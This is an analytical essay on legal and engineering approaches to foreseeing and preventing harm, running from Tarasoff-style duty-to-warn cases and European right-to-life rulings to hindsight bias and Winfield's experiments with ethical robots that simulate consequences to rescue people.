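A murder in 2001 led courts to decide how strictly to read this rule. David Goldstein, a therapist in Los Angeles, was treating Geno Colello, a former police officer who was distraught that his ex-girlfriend was seeing another man, Keith Ewing. On 21 June, Colello told his father that he was thinking of harming Ewing. The father told Goldstein, who arranged for Colello to enter a hospital that evening. The hospital's psychiatrist discharged Colello the next day, although Goldstein urged him not to. On 23 June, Colello killed Ewing and then himself. Goldstein had not warned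 Ewing or the police.

The trial court dismissed a claim by Ewing's parents because the therapist, Goldstein, had not heard the threat from the patient himself. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004). The judges held that a threat counts if a close relative passes it on to help with the patient's treatment. They noted that Goldstein had trusted what Colello's father told him enough to put Colello in hospital, so it would be odd to treat the same account as irrelevant to Ewing's safety.

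But the relative has to report a threat. If the father had said only that he believed his son was dangerous, his opinion would not have created a duty. This requirement makes the rule easier to apply, but a parent's settled fear may sometimes be better evidence of danger than an angry remark. The requirement also fits awkwardly with the reason for accepting the father's report, which was that useful information should count no matter who provides it.

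In the same judgment, the court held that section 43.92 had eliminated the "should have determined" part of the 1976 rule, so a therapist has to act only if the threat actually leads him to believe that the patient poses a risk of grave bodily injury. This brought California close to adopting Mosk's view. In a second case, this one against the hospital, the California Court of Appeal added that jurors need no expert to help them decide what a therapist believed (*Ewing v Northridge*, 2004).

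Weinstock and colleagues, who opposed the two rulings, describe a perverse result in which a therapist who took a threat seriously and hospitalized the patient could be liable for not also warning the victim, while one who dismissed the threat without assessing it would apparently have no duty, because he never believed it. Kiesewetter makes the same complaint about the subjective view of moral duty. Jurors can reduce the problem by inferring belief from conduct, as they might from Goldstein's efforts to keep Colello in hospital, but they have little evidence of belief when a therapist does nothing.

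The rulings also treated a warning as the only way to meet the duty. Weinstock, who lobbied for a change on behalf of the California Psychiatric Association, and his colleagues argued that a warning can inflame a dangerous situation and that hospital treatment may protect the victim better. The California Legislature's *AB 733* (2006) kept the requirement of a communicated threat but reworded the rest of the section. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police is now safe from a claim for failing to protect the victim. A therapist who is sued after choosing another method has to show that it was reasonable.

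A later amendment renamed the duty a "duty to protect" without changing its content. In the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, current to January 2025, the duty still applies only if a patient has communicated a threat. A separate duty now leaves therapists less choice. According to CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, the state's marriage and family therapists must notify local police within 24 hours when a patient makes such a threat.

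### Other states and the meaning of a threshold

The most detailed recent count comes from a report that the University of Washington prepared for its state legislature in December 2017. Kuszler and Price (2018), in *Volk v. DeMeerleer Study*, cover the fifty states and the District of Columbia:

| Rule | Number of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Therapists must warn or protect | 34 |
| Therapists may break confidentiality but do not have to | 9 |
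| No recognised duty | 8 |

All but two of the 34 require a serious, imminent and explicit threat of physical harm or death. Nearly all limit the duty to victims the therapist can identify or people in a defined zone of risk, but Wisconsin extends it to anyone whose injury is foreseeable.

Washington's own rule had just become much broader. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), a psychiatrist's outpatient had killed his former girlfriend and her son, and then himself, without ever telling the psychiatrist that he meant to harm her or her son. The state's Supreme Court held that the psychiatrist could owe a duty to foreseeable victims. This rule is close to California's 1976 standard and covers dangerous patients who don't disclose their plans.

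Half of the mental health providers surveyed in Washington had changed how they worked within a year of a ruling that alarmed the profession. Some were screening out patients they considered high risk, and others were calling the police or seeking commitment more often. Malpractice insurers had seen no increase in claims. Because the survey took place so soon after the ruling, it may exaggerate the lasting effect, but turning away high-risk patients is one of the harms that critics of the Tarasoff ruling had predicted.

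Even a narrow rule can leave therapists unsure what its words mean. Johnson and colleagues found that commentators disagree about whether an "imminent" threat is one the patient might carry out within a few days, a few weeks or several months, and that courts differ too. Poddar made his threat about two months before he killed Tarasoff, so on the shortest reading Moore would have had no duty to warn her in August. Johnson and colleagues report that some experts advise therapists to worry less about timing and more about whether the patient could carry out the threat.

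Doctors disagree just as widely about probability. In many American states, they must report child abuse when they have a "reasonable suspicion" of it. Levi and Brown (2005), in *Reasonable Suspicion*, asked 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania how probable abuse had to be before they would say they had one:

| Probability of abuse required | Share of paediatricians |
|---|---|
| 10–35% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 25% |
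| 60–70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

By the break-even formula, reporting at a 10% probability makes sense if a correct report does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm. Waiting for 75% makes sense only if a needless report does three times as much harm as a correct one does good. The paediatricians were interpreting a legal phrase and may not have weighed harm against good at all. But two of them could examine the same child, agree about the evidence, and still disagree about whether the law required a report. The phrase "serious danger" in the 1976 ruling leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

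### How well clinicians can predict violence

Researchers have developed better methods of predicting violence since the 1970s, when psychiatrists mostly relied on their own judgement. A modern risk tool scores a person on factors such as past violence, age and drug use. In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), Fazel, Singh and colleagues pooled results for such tools from 73 samples totalling nearly 25,000 people. About 24% of these people offended during follow-up, which averaged roughly four years.

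For tools designed to predict violence, the median positive predictive value was 41%, so more than half of the people they flagged did not go on to commit a violent offence. Low-risk ratings were more reliable. In the median sample, 91% of the people who received one committed no violent offence. The tools flagged about 92% of the people who became violent, but also about 64% of those who did not.

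Those samples contained many prisoners and forensic patients, among whom violence is fairly common, so the same tool would do much worse in an ordinary clinic. In *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness with a clinical prediction tool* (2017), Fazel, Wolf and colleagues tested a newer tool on the records of about 75,000 people in Sweden with schizophrenia-related or bipolar disorders. When they flagged everyone with at least a 5% predicted risk of violent crime within a year, about 11% of the people flagged committed a violent crime in that time. More than 99% of the people they did not flag committed none.

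Suppose a clinic has 1,000 outpatients, and 10 of them will seriously injure someone in the next year. A broad tool with the error rates from the 2012 review would flag 643 patients, of whom 9 would be violent. A more selective tool might catch 60% of the violent patients and flag only 6% of the others. It would flag 65 patients, of whom 6 would be violent, and would miss the other 4 violent patients.

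Now suppose the therapist uses the selective tool only on patients who have threatened a particular person, and 10% of those patients will attack someone. The table shows results for 1,000 patients of each kind, though a single clinic would see far fewer than 1,000 who make threats.

| Patients assessed | Tool | Correct alarms | False alarms | Violent patients missed | Positive predictive value |
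|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outpatients | Broad | 9 | 634 | 1 | 1.4% |
| All outpatients | Selective | 6 | 59 | 4 | 9% |
| Those who have made a threat | Selective | 60 | 54 | 40 | 53% |

The tool would probably do less well on the last group than this, because a threat often accompanies the other risk factors it measures and so is not independent evidence. The 10% figure is also invented. Even so, the comparison gives a better reason for the California statute than the convenience of therapists. The statute applies only when a patient has made a threat, and violence is more common among such patients, so a larger share of warnings will be correct. But it leaves therapists with no duty to protect the victims of patients who make no threat, such as the woman and boy in the Volk case.

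*Tarasoff as a Duty to Treat* proposes a still narrower rule. A therapist would normally be liable only if he knew that the patient had genuinely threatened an identified person and had also done something to carry out the threat. He would have to commit or treat the patient, but would not have to warn the victim or the police unless the law imposed the same duty on everyone else. Requiring preparations as well as a threat should reduce false alarms further. But the rule depends on the therapist finding out about the preparations, and a patient who has left therapy, as Poddar had, will not tell him about them.

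The clinic's figures also help to test Clark's prediction. Suppose the therapists warn a potential victim about each of the 65 patients whom the selective tool flags, and the warnings prevent 3 of the 6 attacks that the tool correctly predicts. If the breach of trust turns more than 3 of the other 59 patients violent, or about 5%, the warnings cause more attacks than they prevent. Any violence by patients who avoid treatment because they fear a warning would add to the attacks caused. The majority was right that a warning harms a patient less than commitment does, but it considered mainly the harm to that patient. Clark's argument concerns harm to other people, and only evidence about what happened after the ruling could show whether he was right.

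### Homicides after the duty-to-warn laws

In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), the economist Griffin Edwards looked for that evidence in homicide statistics. American states adopted their rules in different years and forms, which gave him something like an experiment. He used death certificate data from 1981 to 2003 to compare each state's homicide rate before and after it adopted a rule. He adjusted for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, police spending, alcohol taxes and the number of psychologists.

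Edwards found that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. The published version of his paper, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), reports this as 0.4 additional deaths a year per 100,000 people. He suggests that patients conceal violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that some therapists avoid dangerous patients or prefer not to ask about violence. Clark had predicted this in 1976.

Edwards's checks rule out some simple alternative explanations. The estimated effect was larger when he excluded killings by strangers, as expected if the laws matter mainly when a patient has a particular victim in mind. Future laws did not predict current homicides, so states do not seem to have passed them in response to rising murder rates. The laws should not affect car theft, larceny or robbery, and only 3 of 30 estimates for those crimes reached a lenient level of statistical significance, about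 as many as chance would produce.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, and all of the increase came from this group, their homicides would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. That is possible, but he infers the link between the laws and the killings from state totals, and his data don't show who was in treatment, what patients told their therapists, or whether anyone gave a warning.

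The timing of the laws also makes their effect hard to separate from that of crack cocaine. Many states adopted their laws between 1985 and 1991, when crack was driving up murder rates in some cities much faster than in others. Edwards acknowledges that good national measures of crack use are scarce, and he used drug-related deaths and federal arrests instead. Crack would probably have raised robbery too, so the lack of any clear effect on robbery is evidence against crack as the explanation, but does not rule it out.

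His results also depend on how he classified the laws. He counted states such as Alabama and Georgia as having a mandatory duty because their courts had indicated they would impose one in a suitable case. Johnson and colleagues note that another survey listed the same states as having no legal guidance. Therapists everywhere had heard of the Tarasoff case, and some in states without a law may have acted as if they had a duty, which could hide part of any real effect.

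The study gives serious reason to doubt that warnings do as little harm as the majority assumed, but it is too indirect to establish that they cause deaths. Edwards concludes that states could reduce homicides by abolishing the duty or letting therapists decide when to warn. However, his estimates for laws that leave the decision to therapists were too imprecise to show whether they raise or lower the homicide rate.

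## The Osman and Kurt cases and "real and immediate" risk

The campus police in California had no legal duty to protect Tatiana Tarasoff, but in Europe her parents could have argued that the state had failed to protect her life. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it to mean that police and other public bodies must sometimes protect one person from another's violence.

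### The teacher and the Osman family

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). In 1986, the headmaster of a London school noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. By March 1987, Paget-Lewis had given Ahmet money, photographed him and followed Ahmet's friend Leslie Green home. Sexual graffiti about the two boys appeared near the school, and their files disappeared from the school office. The headmaster met the police several times. In April, Paget-Lewis changed his surname to Osman. A psychiatrist who examined him found personality problems but no mental illness, and in August the education authority let him teach at other schools.

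Meanwhile, someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car tyres, smashed the windscreen and jammed their front door lock with glue. In December 1987, Paget-Lewis's car hit a van in which Leslie was a passenger, and he told the van's driver that in a few months he would be "doing life". A week later, he told education officials that he blamed the deputy head, Kenneth Perkins, for the loss of his job. The police went to his house on 17 December to arrest him for criminal damage, but he was out. They put his name on the national police computer but did little else to find him.

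In January he stole a shotgun. On 7 March 1988 he killed Ahmet's father, Ali, and seriously wounded Ahmet, then drove to Perkins's home, where he wounded Perkins and killed his son. He asked the officers who arrested him why they had not stopped him, since he had given them "all the warning signs".

### The five parts of the Osman test

English judges dismissed the family's negligence claim on grounds of public policy, so the family went to Strasbourg. The judges there set out what a family in this position has to show:

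- The authorities knew of the risk, or ought to have known. The British government wanted to limit the duty to cases of gross negligence or wilful disregard, but the judges thought that would give people too little protection.
- They knew or ought to have known *at the time*. What came to light later does not count.
- The risk was "real and immediate", and it was a risk to life. The judges did not consider any of the vandalism life-threatening.
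- It threatened an identified person or people. The judges thought Paget-Lewis's darkest remarks probably referred to Perkins, and that if he hit the van on purpose, his target was Leslie.
- The authorities failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid the risk. The judges doubted that searching Paget-Lewis's home or trying to have him detained would have achieved anything, and they said the police were entitled to give weight to the presumption of innocence.

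The judges found no breach of Article 2, although they held that the English courts had wrongly denied the family a hearing.

The judges' treatment of the vandalism is unconvincing. They said that no evidence pointed to Paget-Lewis, but the detective in charge had written that there was "no doubt in everybody's mind" that he was responsible. The detective believed Paget-Lewis had done it but could not prove it. Police need evidence of a past crime to arrest someone, but they can have good reason to expect danger without it. The police could have telephoned the Osmans to say that Paget-Lewis had avoided arrest, and the family complained that nobody did. By the break-even formula, a phone call is worth making at a probability of harm far too low to justify an arrest. The Osman test does not lower its initial threshold for less burdensome precautions, because the state owes the victim no protective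 measures of this kind until the risk is real and immediate.

### A suicide risk of 5%

The Strasbourg judges did not say how probable a death had to be. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes the English judge Lord Phillips, who wrote in 2001 that Osman concerned "a very high degree of risk". In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court accepted a much lower risk.

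*Rabone and four unresolved problems in mental health law* (Szmukler, Richardson and Owen, 2013) describes the case of Melanie Rabone, who was 24 and had suffered from depression since 2000. She went into hospital on 4 March 2005 after a suicide attempt, left on 18 March, and returned on 11 April. On 19 April her psychiatrist let her go home for two days. She hanged herself in a park on 20 April.

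*Hindsight bias and the overestimation of suicide risk in expert testimony* (Large, Ryan and Callaghan, 2012) reports that the psychiatrist engaged by her parents put her immediate risk on 19 April at about 70%. The hospital trust's expert put it at 5% on 19 April, 10% on 20 April and 20% on 21 April. The Supreme Court held that the trust had breached Article 2, and even the figures from the trust's own expert were high enough to make the risk real.

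The summary *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation* by JUSTICE, a law reform group that intervened in the case, gives the court's definitions. A real risk is "substantial or significant" and not "remote or fanciful". An immediate risk is "present and continuing", even if the harm itself is not imminent. The hospital could therefore owe Rabone protection on 19 April even if she was more likely to die two days later. The definition excludes a danger that does not yet exist but might develop.

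Both experts' figures look too high. About 2% of people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm die by suicide within a year, so a 20% risk over a few days would be ten times that group's risk over a whole year. Rabone was in a worse crisis than most of them, but clinicians cannot reliably identify patients at such extreme risk. *Look back in anger* quotes an illustration in which 1 in 250 patients die by suicide in the year after discharge, rising to only 1 in 100 among those a risk tool rates as high risk.

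A lower figure would not necessarily have excused the hospital, because refusing two days' leave is a fairly small burden. At a 5% risk, refusing is worthwhile if a death is more than 19 times as bad as needlessly keeping a patient in. At 0.5%, a death has to be more than 199 times as bad, and most people would still accept that it is. Keeping someone in hospital for months is a greater burden. Medical Protection's *The Rabone case* reports Professor Rix's warning that the court had set a low threshold, and that depressed patients might now be detained for longer when suicide is unlikely.

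The ruling may not lower the threshold for the police, however. The judges stressed that Rabone was extremely vulnerable and that the hospital had assumed responsibility for her. She was also under its control, since her doctors could have detained her if she had insisted on leaving. The police had no comparable control over Paget-Lewis or responsibility for the Osmans.

### The killing of Senay Kurt's son

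In *Kurt v. Austria*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2021, the authorities had much clearer evidence of danger. Senay Kurt first called the police in July 2010, after her husband, whom the judgment calls E., beat her. The police barred him from the family home for two weeks, and he obeyed. In January 2011 a court convicted him of bodily harm and making dangerous threats, and gave him a suspended sentence.

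In early 2012 E. began gambling again. Kurt said that from March he threatened every day to kill her, and to kill their children in front of her. On 19 May, during an argument about separation, he choked and raped her. Three days later she filed for divorce and went to the police with a counsellor. The officers photographed her injuries and questioned her, E. and both children. They checked the firearms register, which showed no weapon, and noted that the violence was escalating. They barred E. from the family's flat and from her parents' flat, and took his keys. The prosecutor opened a criminal case but did not detain him.

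On 25 May, E. went to the children's school and asked his son's teacher if he could speak to the boy alone to give him some money. Nobody had told her about the violence at home, and she agreed. E. shot his son in the school basement and then killed himself. The boy died two days later. Police barring orders could not cover schools at the time, but a court order could.

### A duty to assess the risk

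All 17 judges agreed on how the Osman test should apply to domestic violence. When the authorities receive a complaint, they must respond at once and assess the risk that someone will be killed. The assessment must be "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive". Officers should take the victim's view seriously without relying on it, because fear or attachment may lead her to play down the danger or withdraw a complaint. They must ask about risk factors she hasn't mentioned, such as weapons, and consider every potential victim, since a mother and her children may face different levels of risk. The judges also said officers should keep a basic record of the assessment and share what they learn with people such as teachers.

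This is a legal version of the duty to inform oneself. Authorities that never asked the right questions cannot use their ignorance as a defense. The Strasbourg judges expect police officers to do much more than the Tarasoff majority expected of a therapist, which was to give a moment's thought to who the victim might be.

The judges also adapted the time horizon to domestic violence. Paget-Lewis's attack was a single incident, but a violent partner may attack repeatedly over months or years, often with growing severity. An Italian network of women's organisations asked the court to replace "immediate risk" with "present risk" in such cases. The judges kept the word "immediate" but said it could apply even when nobody could predict the exact time and place of the next attack. They cited *Opuz v. Turkey*, in which a man with six reported episodes of violence had been prowling with knives and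 guns before he killed his wife's mother. In *Talpis v. Italy*, the police had already dealt with a drunk and violent husband twice in one night. A history of escalation can therefore make a risk immediate even without any sign that the next attack will happen that day.

Locking someone up requires more precise foresight. The judges noted that a state may detain a person purely to prevent a crime only if the authorities can specify the crime, including its place, time and victims. Their earlier rulings had allowed such detention for four hours in one case and eight in another. Pre-trial detention can last longer, but it requires a reasonable suspicion that the person has already committed an offence. E. was suspected of rape, so the prosecutor could have considered pre-trial detention, but even the dissenters would not question his decision to leave E. free.

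### Why the judges disagreed

Ten judges found no breach of Article 2, and seven dissented. They disagreed mainly about what the evidence showed before the shooting.

| Evidence | Majority | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to kill the children | Aimed at their mother | Explicit threats to the children's lives |
| Earlier violence | Mostly against Kurt, who was its main target | A danger to the whole family |
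| No registered gun | A proper check, and nothing suggested he would get one | Officers should have asked Kurt whether he had one |
| No violence outside the home | No sign of danger at the school | Little reassurance, since he was now barred from home |
| Assessment of the children's risk | A separate one would have changed nothing | Nobody properly assessed whether he might kill them |

The dissenters were right about the gun and the school. Kurt later said that her husband had told her he could easily get a weapon, so asking about weapons might have changed the officers' assessment. The dissenters also wrote that "Violence is person-dependent, not place-dependent," and a man who means to hurt his children has no reason to do it only at home.

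Some of their statistics are less helpful. They cited research in which 43% of women murdered in domestic assaults had been strangled by their partner in the previous year. An officer can't work out from that figure how many women who have been strangled will later be murdered. According to the same research, strangulation made homicide seven times as likely, but seven times a very small risk can still be small. Neither figure concerns children.

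A small precaution avoids much of this difficulty. Austrian police issued 7,647 barring orders in 2012. Suppose that eight of those cases ended in the killing of a child. Detaining every man concerned would include 7,639 who were not going to kill a child, but telling each school would take only 7,647 phone calls, or about 956 for each killing. Even if the calls prevented only one in ten of those killings, each life saved would take fewer than 10,000 calls. The eight judges who signed a separate opinion supporting the majority warned that a general risk cannot by itself justify cutting off a parent's contact with a child. But a teacher who knows about a barring order can refuse to leave a father alone with his son without ending their relationship.

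Austria changed its law in response to the case. From September 2013, police could bar a violent parent from the schools of endangered children under 14, and had to inform the head teacher when they did. Since 2020, a barred person has had to stay 100 metres away from anyone protected, wherever they are, so officers no longer have to predict where an attack will happen.

Later rulings suggest that the majority's view of E.'s threats did not make the duty unenforceable. In *Landi v. Italy* (2022), the Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 2 because prosecutors had stayed passive before a violent man killed his partner's one-year-old son. It found another breach in *Vieru v. the Republic of Moldova* (2024), where a woman who had suffered violence from her former husband died in a fall.

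### Judging foresight after the event

Judges in these cases already know that someone died, which may make the danger seem more obvious than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested its effect on legal judgements in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood that might damage a riverside property. Others learned that the city had taken no precautions and the flood had happened, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent. In the first group, 24% called for precautions, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking them. A third group received instructions designed to reduce the bias, but these made no significant difference.

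After a flood, it is reasonable to somewhat raise one's estimate of how likely it was. Suppose a judge initially thinks the chance of a flood is either 5% or 20%, with both equally likely. If a flood then happens, the higher figure becomes four times as likely as the lower one, and the judge's estimate should rise from 12.5% to 17%. But negligence depends on what the city could have known beforehand, so the judge should ignore this evidence when deciding whether the city was at fault.

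Other researchers have found a similar effect in cases like Tarasoff's. People rated a therapist's actions as less reasonable when they learned that the patient had later become violent. Professionals may be less prone to hindsight bias in some of their judgments. In an experiment with 235 psychiatrists, those who learned that a patient had killed themselves or someone else showed the bias when they estimated the earlier risk, but not when they judged whether the care had been negligent.

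Hindsight bias does not appear every time, either. *Complexity in simulation-based education* describes it as a robust effect and cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it. But in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as *less* foreseeable after learning what had happened, although they still misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to the result.

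Independent inquiries into killings by mental health patients in England usually find that the killing was not predictable. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* (Deshpande, Sinclair and Baldwin, 2025) examined 162 of these inquiries. Of the 105 that gave a firm view on both predictability and preventability, 86 found the killing neither predictable nor preventable, 10 found it preventable but not predictable, and 9 found it predictable. However, none of the 162 reports addressed cognitive bias, and only 8 clearly defined "predictable" and "preventable", so it is hard to know how far their conclusions reflect the evidence available before the killing.

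The Strasbourg judges were aware of the problem of hindsight, and in both Osman and Kurt they found that the authorities had not breached Article 2. But a judge who tries hard to avoid hindsight can become too forgiving. The majority in Kurt said that a separate assessment of the children would have made no difference, which is a guess made years later about what officers would have found. A written record of the questions the officers asked, the answers they received and the risk they assigned to each child would have given the judges better evidence.

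## Robots that stop a person from walking into a hole

Engineers who want a robot to protect people have to decide beforehand what it will predict and how far ahead, whereas a court works out afterwards what a police officer could have foreseen.

Isaac Asimov published his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 short story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. The Second requires a robot to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

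A robot can mostly obey the first half of Asimov's First Law without predicting what people will do. For example, a sensor can stop its wheels when someone steps in front of it. The inaction clause requires much more foresight, because the robot has to work out what will happen to the people around it if it does nothing, and whether anything it could do would lead to a better result. Asimov's wording sets no minimum probability or time limit, so a robot that followed it literally would have to act on every remote danger to anyone it could help. Engineers who borrowed the law had to add their own limits.

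### Simulating each action before choosing one

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) described a robot that follows a small part of this law. They used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, one as the rescuer and another as a stand-in for a human. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena 2.2 metres by 1.8 metres. The stand-in could steer around obstacles but had no information about the hole, so it drove straight toward it.

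The rescuer relied on what the team called a consequence engine, a simulator containing a model of the arena, the stand-in and the rescuer itself. Every half second, the program went through the same steps:

1. It read the position and heading of each robot from a camera tracking system.
2. It listed about 30 places the rescuer could move to.
3. It simulated the next ten seconds for each of these moves.
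4. It scored the results and used the scores to choose a move.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 runs of ten seconds each. In ten seconds the stand-in could travel 0.7 metres and the rescuer up to one metre. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut the number of moves the program could compare from 30 to 15.

The program had little to calculate about the danger, because the programmers had given it the hole's location and built in the assumption that the stand-in would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed.

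Winfield and his colleagues explained how a robot chooses an action with a simplified example in which the robot and a human are both approaching a hole. Outcomes are scored 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision, and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
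| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the lowest score for the human. The human's scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot turns right and collides with her, although standing still would have been perfectly safe for the robot.

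The two halves of the First Law conflict in this example, because the robot injures the human if it hits her and allows her to come to harm if it does not. The rule resolves the conflict by measuring both harms on the same scale, so it would accept a collision scored 9 to prevent a fall scored 10. On Philippa Foot's view of rights, a difference that small would presumably not justify interfering with someone. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), fairly judged the robot "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences, but not necessarily able to choose the right action overall.

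The scores also treat the fall as certain. If the human had a probability p of falling, standing still would have an expected score of 10p, compared with 4 for a collision, so colliding would be better only if p was above 40%. The e-puck could not make this comparison, because it had time to simulate only one future for each action. The pedestrian-crossing systems in self-driving research do estimate a probability, which a robot could compare with such a threshold.

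A shouted warning would be worth giving at a much lower probability of harm, and Mill preferred warning people to using force. But the e-puck could only choose where to move, so it could not give a warning.

### One person in danger, then two

In the first trial, the rescuer was alone, and the direct route to its destination led through the hole. It went around the hole every time. The second trial added one stand-in, which the rescuer saved in every run. In a typical run, the simulator detected the danger about four seconds after the start, and the rescuer turned and reached the stand-in less than two seconds later. The stand-in's own collision avoidance then steered it away from the hole, so the two robots never had to touch.

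A robot that rushed at anything moving toward the hole would also have had a perfect record in this trial, because the stand-in always headed for the hole and could not see it. The trial could reveal misses, but it could not show whether the robot would step in unnecessarily, and most people who walk toward a hole in the pavement would notice it and go around.

For the third trial, the team added a second stand-in, the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs:

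| Stand-ins saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The rescuer saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. In 14 runs it saved neither stand-in, though Winfield thought there had clearly been time to save one. Videos showed the rescuer starting toward one, turning toward the other almost at once, and losing so much time that it reached neither, which Winfield called dithering.

The problem arose because the program started again from the current positions every half second, with no record of its previous choice. When the two stand-ins were in almost equal danger, a tiny change in their positions could reverse the choice, so the program kept interrupting a rescue that was already under way. Starting again had been useful with only one stand-in, because the stand-in did not drive in a perfectly straight line and frequent new predictions corrected the error as the rescuer got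 closer.

The successful rescues depended partly on luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the simulator sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other. The rescuer then set off toward one stand-in earlier, and occasionally it finished in time to save the second.

### Making the robot stick to a choice

The team chose not to program the rescuer to prefer one stand-in because they thought a rule about whom to save should be decided on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to build in a preference for some people over others, but it doesn't rule out choosing at random. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov had already thought of this, and quoted a passage from the novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice.

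In their workshop slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) blamed the indecision on the robot's lack of memory. They considered making the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but called this "just as bad".

That seems too harsh, at least for this experiment. If there was always time to save one stand-in, a robot that chose one and kept going would have saved at least 33 of the 66, while the actual robot saved 22. Sticking with the first choice would be a mistake if that person stopped on their own while the other kept walking. A robot could handle both situations by switching only when going to the other person became clearly better, or when the first person was safe or out of reach.

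Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield included such a margin in a later robot. Its supervising program overrode the current course only if the best action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, on a scale where a person's safety ran from 0 to 1. This kept small measurement errors from causing unnecessary switches.

### The ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, proposed putting the prediction and the rules into an "ethical layer", a separate program that supervises the robot's ordinary controller. The design has four modules:

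- The *generation* module proposes actions, including some that the ordinary controller would not consider.
- The *prediction* module simulates the result of each action.
- The *evaluation* module scores the results and can block an action or impose one.
- The *interpretation* module explains the choice to people.

They built the first three but not the fourth. Keeping the layer separate would let engineers check it without checking the rest of the robot.

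They tested the design with two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, in an arena 3 metres by 2.5 metres. One NAO again stood in for a human. Two small tables marked possible destinations, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. The stand-in walked at no more than 3 centimetres a second and the rescuer at up to 8, which gave the rescuer a good chance of getting in front.

The rescuer assumed that the stand-in would walk straight to whichever table was closer to the stand-in's line of gaze. It then considered going to either of the two tables or to one of three evenly spaced points along the stand-in's expected path. Both robots stopped if they came within half a metre of each other, so the rescuer could protect the stand-in by getting in its way. The program repeated the whole process about once a second.

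The stand-in's safety score depended on d, the predicted final distance in metres between it and the dangerous table:

**q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))**

The score is about 0.08 at the table and 0.92 half a metre away. The program counted the stand-in as in danger if the score was 0.75 or lower, meaning about 36 centimetres or less from the table. When it did, it chose an action based only on the stand-in's safety, ignoring the rescuer's safety and any orders.

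*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) reports four experiments, each designed to test how the robot ranked Asimov's laws, and includes the paths from five trials of each.

| Stand-in | Rescuer's starting goal | What the rescuer did |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still | Dangerous table | Went to the safe table instead |
| Stays still but gives an order | Dangerous table, as ordered | Obeyed |
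| Walks to the dangerous table | Safe table | Blocked the stand-in, then went to the safe table |
| Gives an order, then walks to the dangerous table | Safe table, as ordered | Blocked the stand-in, then obeyed |

In a variation described in the 2016 paper, the stand-in walked to a safe table and the rescuer did not intervene. This tested for one kind of false alarm, though one that was easy to avoid because the rescuer already knew which table was dangerous.

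The gaze method also had an easy task, because there were only two possible destinations and the stand-in always turned its head toward the one it was walking to. People don't always look where they are going. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues give the example of a child absorbed in her phone who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Her gaze would be on the phone, so it would not show where she was going.

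Vanderelst and Winfield then sent two stand-ins toward two dangerous tables at different speeds. The researchers thought the rescuer should first save whichever was closer to danger and then try to save the other. Instead, it went to the slower one, which was farther from danger, and the researchers had not foreseen this.

The rescuer went to the slow walker because its program searched for the best result from a single action. The score rose with distance from danger, and the rescuer could stop the slow walker while it was still far from danger. The program did not evaluate stopping the fast walker first and then coming back for the slow one. Going to the slow walker would be sensible if the rescuer had time to save only one, but a program that cannot plan two steps ahead cannot determine whether there is time to save both.

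### Checking every possible run

Vanderelst and Winfield thought the solution was formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check whether a program meets a precise specification. An experiment tests a few dozen runs, while a verification tool called a *model checker* works through every possible run of a program or a model of it, so it can find a rare failure or prove that a given failure never occurs.

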